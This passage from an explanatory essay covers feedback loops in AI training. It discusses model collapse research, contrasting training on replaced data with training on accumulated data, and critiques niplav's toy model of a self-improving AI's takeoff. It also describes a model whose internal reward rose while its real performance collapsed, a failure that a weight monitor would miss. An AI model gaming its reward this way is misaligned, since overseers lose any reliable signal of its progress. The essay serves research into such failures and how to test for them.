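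Collapse would not trigger either kind of alarm. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a language model trained in repeated rounds. Its average internal reward rose from 0.24 to 0.66 over four rounds, while its scores on outside tasks collapsed. About 20 steps into the fifth round, the part of the training loss that drives learning fell to exactly zero, and the gradient norm fell from about 0.15 to 0.003. A monitor of the weights would have recorded a stable system even though the model had stopped learning.

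### How the treatment of old data decides the result

A small change to a model can reverse a simulation's result. Adding one weight made the two-state example converge instead of diverging. In research on models that train on their predecessors' output, the result similarly depended on whether old data was kept.

These loops have no reward, but each model's errors enter the next model's training data. Researchers call the resulting decline "model collapse", a term that covers much more than loss of variety. In many early studies, each new model trained only on the previous model's output. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared this with keeping the original data and adding each model's output to it.

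Researchers trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million weights, on simple children's stories. When generated stories replaced the old data, the error on real stories rose with each generation of models. When generated stories were added to the old data, the error stayed level or fell.

A simpler model shows why. Suppose each generation fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, then produces new noisy data for the next. If the first model's expected error is E, replacing the data gives an error of nE after n generations. Accumulating gives

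E(1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds Eπ²/6, or about 1.64E. The data from generation i make up a fraction 1/i of the training set when they first enter it, so their noise adds only 1/i² as much to the squared error.

Accumulating also gives later models more data. To separate the two effects, Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a third design, in which the training set grows just as fast but contains only the latest model's output. In this design, the error grows roughly as the logarithm of n. For comparison, the table adds a fourth case in which all the data are real.

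| Training data for model n | Error at n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One batch from the previous model | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| n batches from the previous model | 2.9 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Original data plus all later output | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |
| n batches of real data | about 0.1 | about 0.01 | about 0.001 |

(Errors are multiples of the first model's error.)

Whether the accumulating models have collapsed depends on the definition. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' theory defines collapse as error that grows without limit, which these models do not show. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as error significantly above what the same amount of natural data would give. The models meet that definition, because their error after 100 generations is about 160 times as high. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) also compares equal amounts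 of data, and finds that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share of the training data shrinks to zero.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one experiment, the error of an image generator had doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues, looking at the same graph, saw no collapse because the error had stopped rising.

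Even a single measure can combine two different failures. Suppose each generation fits a bell curve only to samples from the previous generation's curve. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the curve's width shrinks towards zero while its centre wanders ever further from the true one. The overall distance from the true curve grows without limit because the centre wanders, not because variety is lost.

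Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming results rest on the unrealistic assumption that developers delete all their old data. They still consider the loss of rare kinds of data a real threat. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own image experiment supports that concern. Even when data accumulated, the error of a face generator rose slowly, and the faces lost details such as glasses.

Later theory has narrowed the disagreement but not ended it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that accumulation only delays collapse. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, studied maximum likelihood, a standard method that chooses the model that makes the training data most probable. They proved that, under standard smoothness assumptions, accumulation keeps every generation close to the truth even as the share of real data approaches zero. But they also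 constructed cases that violate those assumptions, where the second model may already be bad even though the first is excellent and the original data are still in the training set.

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, let each new batch contain an unlabelled mixture of real and generated data. Each generation fits a bell curve to everything collected so far. If the batches are of equal size and rₜ is the real share of batch t, the fitted curve approaches the true one exactly when the sum

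r₁/1 + r₂/2 + r₃/3 + …

grows without limit. A constant real share of 1% is enough. So is a share that falls as 1/ln t, but not one that falls as 1/(ln t)². After a million batches, these two shares are about 7.2% and 0.5%. No finite simulation could tell which kind of decline would continue, so only the proof can separate them.

The error can stay bounded even when a loop fails this test. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the expected squared error of the curve's centre never exceeds twice that of the first model.

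Passing the test does not mean the curve improves at a useful speed. When more than half of each batch is generated, their equations imply that the squared error eventually falls as 1/t^(2r), where r is the constant share of real data in each batch. At r = 0.1, halving the error takes 32 times as many batches. At r = 0.01, it takes about 10¹⁵ times as many, so a simulation would show almost no progress even though the theorem guarantees convergence.

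*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still lists accumulation among the remedies, but warns that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse. Both can be true if accumulation limits the damage without removing it.

### A toy model of AI takeoff

One line of code can greatly change the results of a simulation of self-improving AI, as *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model* (niplav, 2020) shows. niplav used the model to explore whether an AI that searches for better versions of itself would improve smoothly or in sudden jumps.

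The program builds a d-dimensional grid in which each point represents a possible algorithm. It gives each point a quality score, roughly between 0 and 256, using a method for drawing artificial mountain ranges. The AI starts at a random point. Its intelligence i equals the quality of its current point multiplied by an outside growth factor. This factor represents improvements such as better hardware and rises by 0.1% a step. At each step the AI climbs to a better neighbouring point if there is one, then searches a block of up to about 2ᵈi² points around it and moves to the best. A more intelligent AI therefore searches more widely, which can lead it to a still better algorithm.

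niplav ran the program for 2,048 steps on 14 grids, once on each. Nine runs had at least one jump after the first step. One of the largest made the AI about 16 times as intelligent. niplav suggested that larger search spaces produce later and larger jumps.

The search rule may explain much of that pattern. At a quality of 256, before any outside growth, the AI can search about 131,000 points in a one-dimensional grid and 524,000 in a three-dimensional one. The five grids without a jump were all smaller than the block that such an AI could search, and the nine with a jump were all larger. In a small grid, the AI could find the best point almost immediately and then had no better point to move to. niplav calls the choice of block size "pretty much arbitrary". If the block grew in proportion to i instead of i², small grids would take longer to search and might produce jumps too.

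The program also fixes long-run growth in advance. In one published run, the quality score rises from 11 to 246 by the fourth step and then stays there, so all further growth comes from the 0.1% a step that niplav set. This growth multiplies intelligence by about 7.7 over the whole run. Intelligence therefore cannot exceed about 2,000, and the model cannot show whether self-improvement would continue without limit.

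niplav makes modest claims for the model. The post describes its conclusions as "very haphazard", and niplav's website labels confidence in it as "highly unlikely". In a later comment on *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, niplav no longer endorsed it much, and wanted to run it with many more samples. niplav also considered the quality scores too evenly spread, because most possible algorithms would be useless and a few would be excellent.

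The model shows that a search for better search methods can produce jumps. niplav thought it might be most valuable for giving sceptics specific assumptions to change. The block size is one they could test immediately.

### How to test a loop

A good test begins with a prediction that the simulation could contradict.

1. **Derive the threshold.** In the single-weight model, growth begins when the gain g exceeds the leak λ. For a more complicated loop, the calculation may require simplifying assumptions, which the later steps can test.

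2. **Sweep the gain across the threshold.** Runs close to the threshold have to be longer. With λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the weight doubles in about 70 steps at g = 1.1, but takes about 690 steps at g = 1.01. A sweep of 100-step runs could easily classify the second setting as stable.

3. **Vary the step size and run length.** If the real process is continuous, the step should shrink until the answer stops changing. If the step is a learning rate, each value is a different system to test, and lower rates need longer runs.

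4. **Remove each stabilising term in turn, then remove them all.** Suppose a leak and a cap can each keep the weights bounded. Removing only the leak leaves the cap in place, and removing only the cap leaves the leak. Both tests would find the weights still bounded, which could suggest that neither term matters. Removing both would reveal the runaway.

5. **Record more than the norm.** The experimenter should log the internal reward, the variety of behaviour and the accuracy on problems kept out of training, and note how often any cap takes effect. Every setting also needs several runs. When Lin combined GRPO with a rule for stopping early, two of three runs beat GRPO's usual average, but a late collapse in the third pulled the mean down to 17.0%.

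6. **Repeat the test in a larger system.** Hwang and Hwang did this when they checked their exploration thresholds in a language model. The threshold may move as the system grows. Homeostasis, for example, had to be much faster relative to learning in the network of 25,000 neurons than in the two-equation model.
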